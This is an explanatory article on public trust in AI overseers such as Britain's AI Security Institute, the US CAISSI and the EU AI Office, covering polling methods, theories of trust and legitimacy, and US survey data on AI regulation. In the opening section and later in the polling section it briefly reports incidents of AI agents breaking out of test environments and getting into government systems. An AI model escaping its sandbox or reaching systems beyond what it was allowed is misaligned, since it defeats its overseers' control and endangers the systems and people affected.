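# Public trust in AI safety institutions and the effect of developers' reputation on regulatory legitimacy

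## The bodies that oversee AI developers and how public opinion is measured

Public trust in AI safety institutions is the willingness of ordinary citizens to rely on the bodies that check the companies building advanced AI. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose general-purpose models can write, program and carry out long tasks for almost any user. Social scientists measure regulatory legitimacy as people's belief that an overseer has the right to make decisions and deserves obedience even from those who dislike the result. Citizens cannot test an AI model themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe about it, and their existing opinion of the developers may influence that decision.

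Politicians have also begun to treat public trust in AI as an economic matter. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that Britain will gain the benefits of AI only if people trust it. The committee adds that recent incidents have damaged that trust, including cases in which AI agents (programs that take many steps without a human prompt) broke out of test environments and got into government systems.

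Most of the evidence on public opinion comes from the United States and Britain. In both countries, the specialist body that tests AI models has no legal power over developers.

### What each overseer can compel

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before and after release for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and reports its findings to the government. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and moved it in July 2026 to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). The institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but it is not a regulator. The Commons committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a developer disagree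 about safety. In the autumn of 2026, the institute lost this access for 17 days. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews.

The American counterpart has changed its name twice, so older polls may use an earlier one. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name matches a September 2026 executive order directing federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as described in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, calls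 it industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre evaluates models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before release. CAISSI cannot require a developer to hand over a model or delay one. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The federal framework for testing the most advanced models is also voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that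 the White House had not released it.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only body covered here with a regulator's full powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, and fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). On 29 August the office sent formal requests about safety and security to developers it did not name, and asked more than 30 other companies to account for their training data (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, 2026). Developers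 that return false or incomplete information risk a fine. Companies can voluntarily follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the law. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories and Meta as a company that has not signed, though the law still binds Meta.

American states have filled part of the gap in federal oversight. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it gives the state no power to approve a model before release.

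Independent evaluators are organisations outside government, such as the American nonprofit METR, that test models or examine a developer's safety practices. They cannot compel developers to do anything. The Associated Press noted that developers promote the evaluators' work but can limit their access and do without their evaluations.

Developers also oversee themselves through safety frameworks, in which a company states what dangerous abilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Where no law requires a framework, the company can rewrite it at will. In September 2026 leading American developers signed further commitments at the White House, covering internal evaluations, outside audits and oversight by company boards. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the commitments. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days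 to recommend what the government should do next, so the American part of this list may soon need revising.

Poll respondents may not know what powers these bodies have. Someone who expresses confidence in "a government agency that tests AI" may be picturing something like the AI Office, which can fine developers, when the agency in their own country can only make requests. Survey answers therefore reflect the question's description of a body at least as much as the body's record.

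### Who answers the poll

Pollsters recruit respondents in two main ways. For a probability panel, the pollster draws names or addresses at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population and invites only the people drawn, so everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. The Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel is a probability panel. An opt-in web panel consists of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for a small payment. The pollster picks a group of them that resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region. YouGov runs opt-in panels in Britain and the United States.

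Opt-in panels are fast and cheap, and many experiments on attitudes to AI use them. Their weakness is that some respondents answer carelessly. Suppose that 2% of adults hold an unusual view, and that 5% of the panel click "yes" or "no" at random. The poll will show 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50%, or 4.4%, more than double the true figure. Random answers hardly change the figure for a view that half the population holds. A surprising result about a small minority on an opt-in panel is therefore more suspect than a result about a large majority.

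Neither method yields a sample that exactly matches the population, so pollsters weight the responses, counting people from underrepresented groups more and people from overrepresented groups less. If adults without a degree make up 60% of the population but 40% of the sample, each of them counts as 60/40, or 1.5 people, and each graduate counts as 40/60, or about 0.67. If 50% of non-graduates and 70% of graduates in the sample favour a rule, raw support is 62% and weighted support is 58%.

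Weighting can correct a sample only for traits that the pollster has measured and for which a population figure exists. No census records how trusting the population is, and people who distrust institutions are probably less willing to answer surveys, since the pollster is an institution too. A sample with the right mix of ages and education levels may therefore still contain too many trusting people. Polls probably overstate trust in both overseers and developers somewhat, though nobody can say by how much. This affects comparisons between two bodies in the same poll less than it affects the absolute level of trust in either.

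The margin of error covers only the chance that a random draw picked unusual people. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 respondents split evenly on a question, it is about 3 percentage points either way. Weighting widens it slightly, because the 1,000 respondents in the example above carry only as much information as about 860 unweighted ones. A subgroup of 200, such as one party's young voters, has a margin of about 7 points. The formula assumes a random draw, so the margin printed for an opt-in panel is valid only if weighting has removed the differences between people who sign up and people who don't. The margin also leaves out the effect of question wording, which can change a result much more than sampling does.

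### How the question shapes the answer

An agree/disagree item presents a statement and asks whether the respondent agrees. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The format also leaves out drawbacks and alternatives, so a statement like "The government should test AI models before release" is easy to accept. A forced-choice item makes the respondent pick between two positions, which brings a trade-off into the question. However, the question writer words both positions, and a weak alternative can produce a lopsided result.

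Pollsters can measure how much wording matters by randomly assigning respondents to two versions of a question, so that the groups differ only by chance and by what they read. Suppose a poll of 1,000 people is split in half. In one half, 78% agree that the government should test models before release. In the other, 61% choose that position over "developers should test their own models, so that useful products arrive sooner". The margin of error on a difference between two groups of 500 is about 6 points, so the 17-point gap is almost certainly an effect of the wording. The first figure shows how many people will accept the idea and the second how many still prefer it when the question mentions a drawback, so neither is the true level of support.

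The "don't know" option needs the same care, because few respondents will have heard of a body like CAISSI. Without that option, many people will rate an organisation they have never heard of, and their ratings will reflect a general feeling about government or technology. A poll that offers "don't know" will usually report both less trust and less distrust than one that leaves it out, even if opinion is the same.

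### Conjoint experiments

A conjoint experiment indirectly measures how much people value a feature of an overseer, such as independence, when something else is also at stake. Respondents see two made-up overseers side by side, each with several features, and choose one. A computer sets the features at random, and each person repeats the choice several times with new pairs. Nearly everybody says yes to a direct question such as "Should an AI regulator be independent?", and their answers do not show how much independence matters to them compared with other things.

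In an invented example, each package combines two features of an overseer: who runs it, and whether it can block the release of a model or only publish its findings. One thousand people each judge five pairs of packages, for a total of 10,000 packages, about 2,500 of each kind.

| Overseer | Can block release | Can only publish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government runs it | 64% | 52% | 58% |
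| Industry runs it | 54% | 30% | 42% |
| Average | 59% | 41% | 50% |

Each figure shows how often respondents picked that kind of package when it appeared. The computer set the features at random, so blocking power was equally common in government and industry packages. The difference between the averages in the right-hand column therefore gives the effect of who is in charge, which is 58 − 42, or 16 points in favour of government. The bottom row gives the effect of blocking power, which is 59 − 41, or 18 points. Both effects are far larger than the 2 points or so that chance would produce in a study of this size.

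In the individual cells, blocking power adds 12 points for a government body and 24 for an industry one, a difference that does not appear in the averages. These imaginary respondents therefore care most about hard powers when they have least confidence in the body that holds them. Political scientists call this an interaction, and measuring one reliably takes a much larger study than measuring an average.

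Conjoint results are easy to over-interpret. A minority who always choose the government-run body can outweigh a majority who lean slightly the other way, so an effect of 16 points does not mean that most people prefer government. The effect also depends on which features the packages include. If every package had also included a price or a political party, the same people might have given less weight to who runs the body. And respondents are choosing between descriptions on a screen, with no experience of either overseer.

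### Why the sponsor matters

Many polls on AI come from organisations with a stake in the answer, including campaign groups that want stricter rules and industry bodies that want lighter ones. A sponsor can usually sway the result without falsifying anything, even if the polling firm does its own work well. It can choose an agree/disagree format, describe a catastrophe or a cure just before the question, and publish only the three most favourable results out of twenty. A percentage on AI regulation is hard to interpret without the country, the date, the kind of panel, the sponsor and the full text respondents read. The sponsor matters much less where a campaign group and a neutral body have asked nearly the same question and got nearly the same answer.

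### Two effects of distrust

Distrust of developers could damage the bodies that oversee them. AISI and CAISI rely on developers' goodwill for access to the models they test, and some of their expertise comes from the same companies. AISI's chief technology officer, for example, once led the governance team at OpenAI. A citizen who thinks badly of OpenAI might take this as a sign of competence or as a sign that the regulator serves the industry, a belief known as perceived capture. Where people hold that belief, conduct that damages a developer's reputation would also damage the overseer's.

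Distrust of developers could also work in the overseers' favour. People who don't believe that a company will police itself have a reason to want an outside body, preferably one with more than voluntary agreements to rely on. The Commons committee followed this reasoning in its report. After citing the year's incidents, it said the government should close several gaps, including the lack of statutory powers over model access and the lack of any power to halt a release.

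A person can want a strong regulator while doubting the one that exists, and a poll that measures only support for regulation will miss the doubt. The main question is whether distrust of developers weakens the bodies meant to oversee them or strengthens demand for those bodies. Answering it requires separate evidence on demand for oversight and on confidence in particular overseers.

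## Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

A person who tells a pollster that they have confidence in an AI safety institute may mean that its staff are competent, that the staff are on the public's side, or that developers ought to do as the institute asks. Researchers treat these as separate beliefs with separate causes, and people can hold one without the others.

### Trust and the reasons for it

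Later researchers most often build on an account of trust from the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the person trusting it, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. Under this definition, people need trust only when they have something to lose.

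The definition distinguishes trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee who distrusts a colleague may still work smoothly with them because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, people who distrust a developer may use its chatbot because their employer requires it, or because they expect a regulator to fine the company if it misbehaves. High usage is therefore weak evidence of trust in developers. A boss who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable, and for that reason they don't trust the boss with it.

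Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three beliefs about the trusted party.

- **Ability** is skill in a particular domain. A team that can detect a model's hacking skills may know nothing about its effects on jobs, so confidence in the first kind of work doesn't carry over to the second.
- **Benevolence** is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. CAISSI's role as a contact point for industry may count against it here with some citizens.
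- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A company devoted to profit at all costs would be consistent, but most people would not credit it with integrity.

Each belief can vary separately, and the lack of any one can undermine trust. People also differ in their general propensity to trust others, which matters most when they know nothing about the other party. Mayer and colleagues proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from third parties, whereas they can judge benevolence only through dealings over time. Few citizens deal directly with an AI overseer, so if the proposal holds outside workplaces, public trust in such bodies depends heavily on what other people say about their integrity.

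That extension is uncertain, because the model describes one person's trust in another within an organisation. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) gives a reason to doubt that it extends to AI systems. Members of the public lack the expertise and time to assess each system they meet, often don't know they are dealing with one, and seldom choose to be subject to it. The paper concludes that judging systems one by one "simply does not scale" and that public trust needs a different model. Overseers are an obvious candidate for part of that model, since citizens would then have to judge a few institutions instead of thousands of products. They would still have to judge those institutions with much the same lack of expertise and time.

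### Well-placed trust

In *What we don't understand about trust*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) called politicians' common goal of increasing trust "a stupid aim". People can trust too much, as those who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff did. She argued that people should trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, so they first need to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. These criteria overlap heavily with those of Mayer and colleagues.

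Average trust is the wrong target, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a country has one careful overseer and one careless one, and half the public trusts each. A publicity campaign that raises trust in both to 70% doesn't help people tell them apart. If trust instead rose to 70% for the careful overseer and fell to 30% for the careless one, the average would still be 50%, but public trust would better reflect which overseer deserves it.

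O'Neill also objected to the polls themselves. A sensible reply to "Do you trust greengrocers?" would be "To do what?" She might trust a particular schoolteacher to teach reading but not to drive the school minibus. General questions about trust in politicians or teachers don't capture that distinction. The objection applies fully to a question like "Do you trust the government on AI?" It applies less to a question that names a body and a task, such as testing whether models can help with cyberattacks, although a respondent who has never heard of the body cannot use the extra detail.

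Onora O'Neill advises institutions to give people evidence of trustworthiness that they can use. Formal accountability often fails at this. A midwife told her that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it accepts returns without question, and so loses money if the socks are bad. An AI overseer might do something similar by publishing its test results and letting outsiders look for errors. Even citizens who don't understand the tests could understand that the overseer was risking embarrassment.

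### The argument against maximising trust in AI

In *Worthy of Trust?* (2025), the political scientists Martino Maggetti and Madalina Busuioc apply a similar argument to AI governance. They observe that much research on attitudes to AI looks for "levers" that will make people more willing to accept the technology. Many of these levers change perceptions without improving the systems, so using them can produce "manufactured trust", meaning more trust than a system's performance warrants. Governments are bringing AI into important public services, where failures have already been common, so people who trust too easily may come to harm.

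Busuioc and Maggetti, in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, accept that unconditional distrust may damage public governance, but argue that some vigilance is necessary for fairness and accountability because sceptical people ask for explanations. Their 2026 article on the subject recommends "calibrated trust", which Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, summarise as trust grounded in vulnerability, accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, similarly conclude that someone with good reason to think an organisation is using AI against their interests should not be won over by the system's design alone.

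Most of this work concerns AI systems, but it applies fairly well to overseers, which can also improve their image faster than their work. Canada's public register of government AI systems illustrates the risk. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) warns that if scrutiny ends with such a register instead of starting there, the register may appear to stabilize public trust while eroding it over time. This is a prediction, because the paper analyzes the register and does not measure public opinion.

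The main difficulty with calibrated trust is that nobody can judge whether trust in a body is too high without knowing how trustworthy the body is. For AI safety institutes, that knowledge is scarce even among specialists. Too little trust also does harm, for example if people ignore a sound warning about a model. Neither point makes maximising trust a good goal, but both mean that a critic who calls public trust in an overseer excessive should offer some evidence about the overseer's work.

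Calls for greater trust need not conflict with the argument either. The Commons committee, for instance, proposed to earn public trust through legal powers over developers. *Regulation and trust* (2026), the introduction to a collection of studies, supports combining the two. It reports that regulation and trust often complement or reinforce each other, and rejects the conventional view that they work against each other. A binding rule reduces how much citizens must trust a developer, but it works only if they can rely on whoever enforces it.

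### Relying on a body while doubting it

A person can rely on an institution and still be vigilant about it. In the early 2000s, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed people in Britain about the government's handling of five risks, including climate change, mobile phone radiation and genetically modified food. They found that the answers varied along two dimensions, general trust (in matters such as competence, care and openness) and scepticism about how the government makes and carries out its policies.

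Because the dimensions were separate, a respondent could score high on both, a combination Poortinga and Pidgeon called critical trust. Someone with critical trust might follow an AI safety institute's warning while suspecting that ministers had toned it down. Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik, in *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, use a related term, "watchful trust", for AI in public administration.

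A poll with a single scale from "no trust" to "complete trust" cannot show that someone trusts an institution in some respects but not others. That person will probably choose a point near the middle, as will people who have no opinion and people who are mildly dissatisfied. A fall from "complete" to "some" trust after a scandal could mean that the public has started paying attention, which Onora O'Neill would presumably consider an improvement.

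### Tools, makers and overseers

Trust also depends on who or what is being trusted. The Collective Intelligence Project surveys people in many countries about AI. Its paper *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that, in three rounds between March and August 2025 with about 1,000 people in each, respondents trusted AI chatbots to act in their best interests but did not trust AI companies to do what is right. The share who trusted their chatbot was about 12 percentage points higher than the share who trusted faith or community leaders. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher than chatbots.

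The two questions were worded differently, which may account for part of the gap. "Act in your best interests" encourages people to think of the help they received last week, while "do what is right" calls for a moral judgement on a corporation. The pattern held over three rounds, but repeating a question cannot remove a bias in its wording. Still, Mayer and colleagues' account can readily explain the result, since users see a chatbot's ability every day but almost nothing of the company's integrity.

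Flanders and Nungsari, who analysed answers from about 41,000 people in 24 countries, argue that trust in an AI system, trust in technology companies and trust in regulators are not interchangeable. They describe two ways that trust in institutions might shape opinion of AI. Some people may welcome AI because they expect competent institutions to steer it, while others may welcome it as a replacement for human institutions they distrust. Flanders and Nungsari cannot tell from their data which explanation applies. CIP's respondents consistently thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, which fits the second explanation. Someone who sees AI as a replacement could trust a chatbot while distrusting both the company behind it and the government body that tests it.

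### The right to decide

Relying on an institution doesn't by itself give it authority. People may rely on METR's tests without anyone having to obey METR. Legitimacy becomes an issue when an institution makes decisions that people must follow even if they dislike them.

Normative legitimacy is whether an institution has the right to decide, by a moral or democratic standard, and perceived legitimacy is whether people believe it does. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) based normative legitimacy on arguments that can establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions even against one's own preferences. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) wrote that people who share a belief in their government's legitimacy comply even when a rule hurts their interests and they could easily escape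 punishment. Without such beliefs, he argued, a government would either be ineffective or have to become a police state.

The more a decision burdens people, the more legitimacy the institution making it needs. An institute that publishes a test report needs little, but a regulator that withdraws a model on which millions of people depend for their work would need a great deal. A body that people accept today could therefore lack the legitimacy it needs once it gains the power to halt releases.

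Scharpf distinguished two sources of democratic legitimacy, drawing on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from responsiveness to what the governed want, chiefly through elections, while output legitimacy comes from solving their common problems effectively. He thought strength in one could not fully make up for weakness in the other. Independent regulators rely mainly on output legitimacy, but they retain some input legitimacy because legislation sets their purposes and means, and an elected majority can overturn their choices or end their independence.

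The European Union's AI Office fits this description, since its powers come from an act that the European Parliament and the member governments adopted. AISI and CAISI test models by agreement, so there is nothing to obey. Developers' own safety frameworks have the weakest claim to legitimacy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades the normative legitimacy of AI governance on a four-level scale and gives the lowest grade to private actors who exercise something like governmental authority without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. A developer who decides alone which dangerous abilities are acceptable in a public model would seem to fall into this category, though a defender could reply that releasing a product is ordinary business until a law says otherwise.

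In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt added a third source, throughput legitimacy, which concerns what happens between the election and the result. She judged it by the efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation of the process. The White House's unpublished framework for testing advanced models would fall short on transparency, however good its contents. Schmidt suggested that corrupt, biased or incompetent processes cast doubt on the whole arrangement, even where elections are sound and policies succeed, while a good process will hardly persuade people to forgive bad policy. Her evidence came from the history of the European Union, not from an experiment, and *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019) describes a continuing debate about how the three sources interact.

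The American psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that people judged the police and the courts largely by whether they had been treated fairly, meaning that they had a chance to state their case, neutral decision-makers and respect. Those who thought the procedure fair were more willing to accept a decision that went against them, and belief in the law's legitimacy predicted compliance better than fear of punishment did.

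The two findings probably concern different kinds of bad result. Tyler's respondents had lost something in an individual case, such as a dispute or a traffic stop, while Schmidt had in mind policies that fail the public. If so, a regulator that blocks a popular model after hearing all sides could keep the acceptance of disappointed users, but it could not expect good hearings to preserve that acceptance if it approved a model that then caused serious harm. Tyler's respondents had also met the officials they were judging, whereas citizens will mostly learn about an AI regulator's procedures second-hand. Even in workplaces, where people know their supervisors, the connection between fairness and trust is poorly understood, according to Colquitt and Rodell's *Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness*.

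The most important distinction for measurement is the political scientist David Easton's, between specific and diffuse support. Specific support is satisfaction with what an institution is currently doing. Diffuse support is a more durable goodwill toward the institution itself, which helps people tolerate decisions they oppose. Perceived legitimacy belongs mainly to diffuse support, which accumulates slowly, and the specialist AI bodies have had only a few years to build it.

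### Hard cases

A trusted body can do poor work. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm with nationality among its inputs, and officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. Courts upheld the authority's strict approach for years. Its legal powers and the confidence of officials gave it input legitimacy on paper, but its process was unfair to the families and its output did them severe harm. The authority was still perceived as legitimate after its actions had lost any normative justification. An AI safety institute's failures could be harder to see, because a test that misses a dangerous ability produces the same clean report as a test of a harmless model, and the public learns the difference only after an incident.

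*A competent body nobody has heard of* is trustworthy but lacks public trust. "It's very miserable if you're trustworthy but not trusted," O'Neill said in Times Higher Education's *Onora O'Neill*. Such a body isn't distrusted, though, and its obscurity doesn't reduce its normative legitimacy. Obscurity becomes dangerous when the body first has to issue a warning or an unwelcome order, because it has no goodwill to draw on.

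Where criticizing the government is risky, survey respondents who fear that it can see their answers may report trust they don't feel. Mayer and colleagues' distinction between trust and cooperation applies here, since coercion can produce cooperation without trust. This matters for any comparison of confidence in regulators between democracies and authoritarian states.

Researchers can partly get around people's fear of admitting distrust with a list experiment. Half the sample sees four harmless statements, and each person reports only how many they agree with. The other half sees the same four plus "I trust the national AI regulator". If the average counts are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of people trust the regulator, although researchers cannot normally tell which ones. If 80% say yes when asked directly, fear or politeness may account for the other 40 points. The method is less precise than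 asking directly. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the 40% would be about 13 points either way.

Suppose two countries adopt the same statute, but the public trusts one country's regulator much more than the other's. The two regulators have equal formal claims to legitimacy. The difference in trust may be justified if one regulator applies the statute more firmly or honestly. It may also have other sources, such as reputation spillover from the companies they regulate. Even trust that was initially undeserved can become justified, because developers and whistleblowers may bring more information to the more trusted regulator, which helps it catch more problems.

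### What a poll on confidence can show

Suppose a poll finds that 55% of people have confidence in a regulator to oversee AI. Those people expect the regulator to do the job well, so the poll comes closest to measuring what Mayer and colleagues call ability and what Easton calls specific support. Repeating the question with the same wording can show change over time. A single survey can show which of two bodies people rate higher and which groups of citizens have the least confidence.

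A survey question about confidence in a regulator cannot establish that people would accept a decision they dislike. That takes a question about a particular unwelcome decision, such as "If the regulator withdrew an AI tool you use, should the company have to comply?" If 55% of respondents have confidence in each of two regulators, but 50% say a company must comply with the first and 30% with the second, the second has much weaker perceived legitimacy, a difference the confidence question would not reveal. Respondents to a hypothetical question haven't lost the tool, so answers before and after a real withdrawal would be better evidence.

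Polls cannot establish whether a regulator is normatively legitimate. A regulator with 90% support may be acting outside the law or violating a minority's rights, while a regulator with a sound mandate may have only 30% support because its task is unpopular. Public opinion is partial evidence of legitimacy, because input legitimacy requires government to respond to what people want. But Scharpf's account also requires institutions that protect minorities and keep officials from serving themselves or special interests, and it is for lawyers, auditors and courts to assess whether a regulator has them.

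## How much regulation people want, and how the question changes the answer

In American polls from 2025 and 2026, between about six in ten and nine in ten people said they want the government to regulate AI more than it does. Much of that spread comes from how the questions were worded. These figures measure demand for regulation, not confidence in existing regulators.

### The size of the majority

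Some of the highest figures come from a Quinnipiac University survey of 1,202 adults in late September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74% who thought it very important. But "guardrails" can mean almost anything, and respondents could approve of them without accepting any tradeoff. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 86% supported the idea while 9% opposed it. This question is more informative because it specifies both a requirement and a drawback. According to 최, in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, the fieldwork ended two days before the White House announced the developers' voluntary commitments, so the answers were not a reaction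 to that announcement.

Quinnipiac also asked respondents to choose among four courses for American AI companies. According to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until evaluators could judge their safety, 47% wanted them to slow down, 14% preferred the current pace and 5% wanted a faster one.

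Eight days later, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research published a poll with a simpler question about pace. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The share satisfied with the current pace was about twice that in the Quinnipiac poll. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly. Two of Quinnipiac's four answers favored slower development, compared with one of AP-NORC's three, and Quinnipiac's question mentioned evaluating safety, which gave people a reason to wait. Both polls support the claim that most Americans want slower development, but neither supports a precise figure.

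*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens that the research company SSRS conducted between 17 February and 20 March 2026. When asked about the government's record on regulating AI, 65% said it had done too little, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% said too little, though that group contained only about 90 people and has a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

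Respondents would need to know how much regulation already exists to answer Annenberg's question properly, and few people could describe it. The 65% therefore probably reflects dissatisfaction. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI in March 2026, up from 69% in April 2025, so the demand for regulation predates the AI agents' break-outs in summer 2026.

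### Support after hearing both sides

The people surveyed for these figures may not have thought about the subject, and might change their minds if they heard the case against regulation. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland designs its surveys to check this. Its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 adults from opt-in panels, conducted in July and August 2025. Respondents received a briefing on AI, followed by five arguments for a proposed rule and five against it. Experts from each side of the debate had reviewed the material.

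The rule covered new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. Each program would have to pass tests run by the government or a government-verified outside body before going into general use. This differs from what AISI and CAISI do, so support for the rule is only indirect evidence of support for their work.

In the full questionnaire for the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), between 77% and 84% of respondents found each argument for the rule convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against it convincing. At the end, 79% favoured the rule and 20% opposed it.

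In February 2026 the Program asked a new sample of 2,509 adults about a similar rule without showing them any arguments, and 78% supported it (Program for Public Consultation, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The ten arguments shown in the 2025 survey therefore seem to have made almost no difference to total support. The comparison is imperfect because the wording changed a little and the surveys were six months apart. Both samples also came from the same suppliers of opt-in panels, so any bias in those panels would affect both figures. Still, if hearing the counterarguments turned many people against the rule, the 2025 survey should have found much more opposition.

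Since 83% of respondents found the first argument in favour convincing and 60% found the first argument against convincing, at least 43% must have found both convincing. Some of them may have seen merit on each side, and others may agree with most things they read. The share who answered "very convincing" separates the two sides better, at 33% to 47% for the arguments in favour and 19% to 25% for the arguments against.

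The most convincing argument against the rule was that federal bureaucrats would gain excessive power and build their own political bias into the tests. It convinced 69% of respondents and 73% of Republicans. Yet 84% of Republicans favoured the rule, so at least 57% of them found the argument convincing and still wanted the rule. Among all respondents, 84% were convinced by an argument that AI corporations are often reckless in pursuit of profit and cut corners on safety testing. These results are consistent with the idea that distrust of developers increases demand for oversight, even among people who are suspicious of the regulator, but they don't prove it because the Program did not randomly vary the arguments to see which changed people's minds.

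While 79% of respondents favoured the rule, 70% rated it above 5 on a scale from 0 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (very acceptable), where 5 was labelled "just tolerable". So at least 9% of respondents favoured the rule but found it no better than tolerable.

Support was 75% among people with a high school education or less and 93% among those with a postgraduate degree, the opposite of what we would expect if demand for regulation came from ignorance. Independents, who had heard the least about AI, were also the least supportive, at 63%. But people can be educated and aware of AI without knowing much about regulation. The Maryland surveys show that people don't abandon regulation once they hear its drawbacks. They don't show whether people know enough to choose between kinds of regulator.

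### Eight versions of the question

The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that favours tighter rules on AI, tested how much wording could change the result. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters, recruited through opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, five of them forced choices. The last column below leaves out "not sure" answers, which made up between 12% and 18% of responses.

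| Question | For oversight | Against | Support among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Forced choice* | | | |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 91% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% | 78% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% | 77% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 75% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 72% |
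| *Support or oppose* | | | |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% | 85% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | 77% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% | 72% |

The 78% support for standards was partly due to an unattractive alternative. The "no regulation" option made users alone responsible for any illegal use of AI, while the "standards" option mentioned bioweapons and the loss of human control. When the institute replaced "no regulation" with a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, support for the same standards fell to 66%, and 21% chose the ban. The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. The 78% who chose standards over no regulation therefore probably include a sizeable group who would prefer stricter regulation.

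The choice between required and voluntary review is the most relevant comparison for American policy, because the federal testing framework is voluntary. Voters preferred required review by nearly three to one. Support was lower among those aged 18 to 34, at 50%, although the margin of error for a group of that size is wide.

Government-led standards had the narrowest lead among the forced choices. Both options in that pair included standards and differed in who would lead them, so some people who want rules would apparently rather leave that work to companies. National-security testing, which is close to what CAISSI does, attracted the least support of all. The institute did not ask voters to judge CAISSI, so neither result shows that they oppose it, but both suggest that support falls somewhat when a question emphasizes the government's role.

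The table also gives some evidence on acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a question proposes. If acquiescence produced the majority, support should be much higher for single proposals than for forced choices. Among people with an opinion, average support was 78% for single proposals and 79% for forced choices. The proposals differ, so this is not a controlled experiment, but there is no sign of a large effect.

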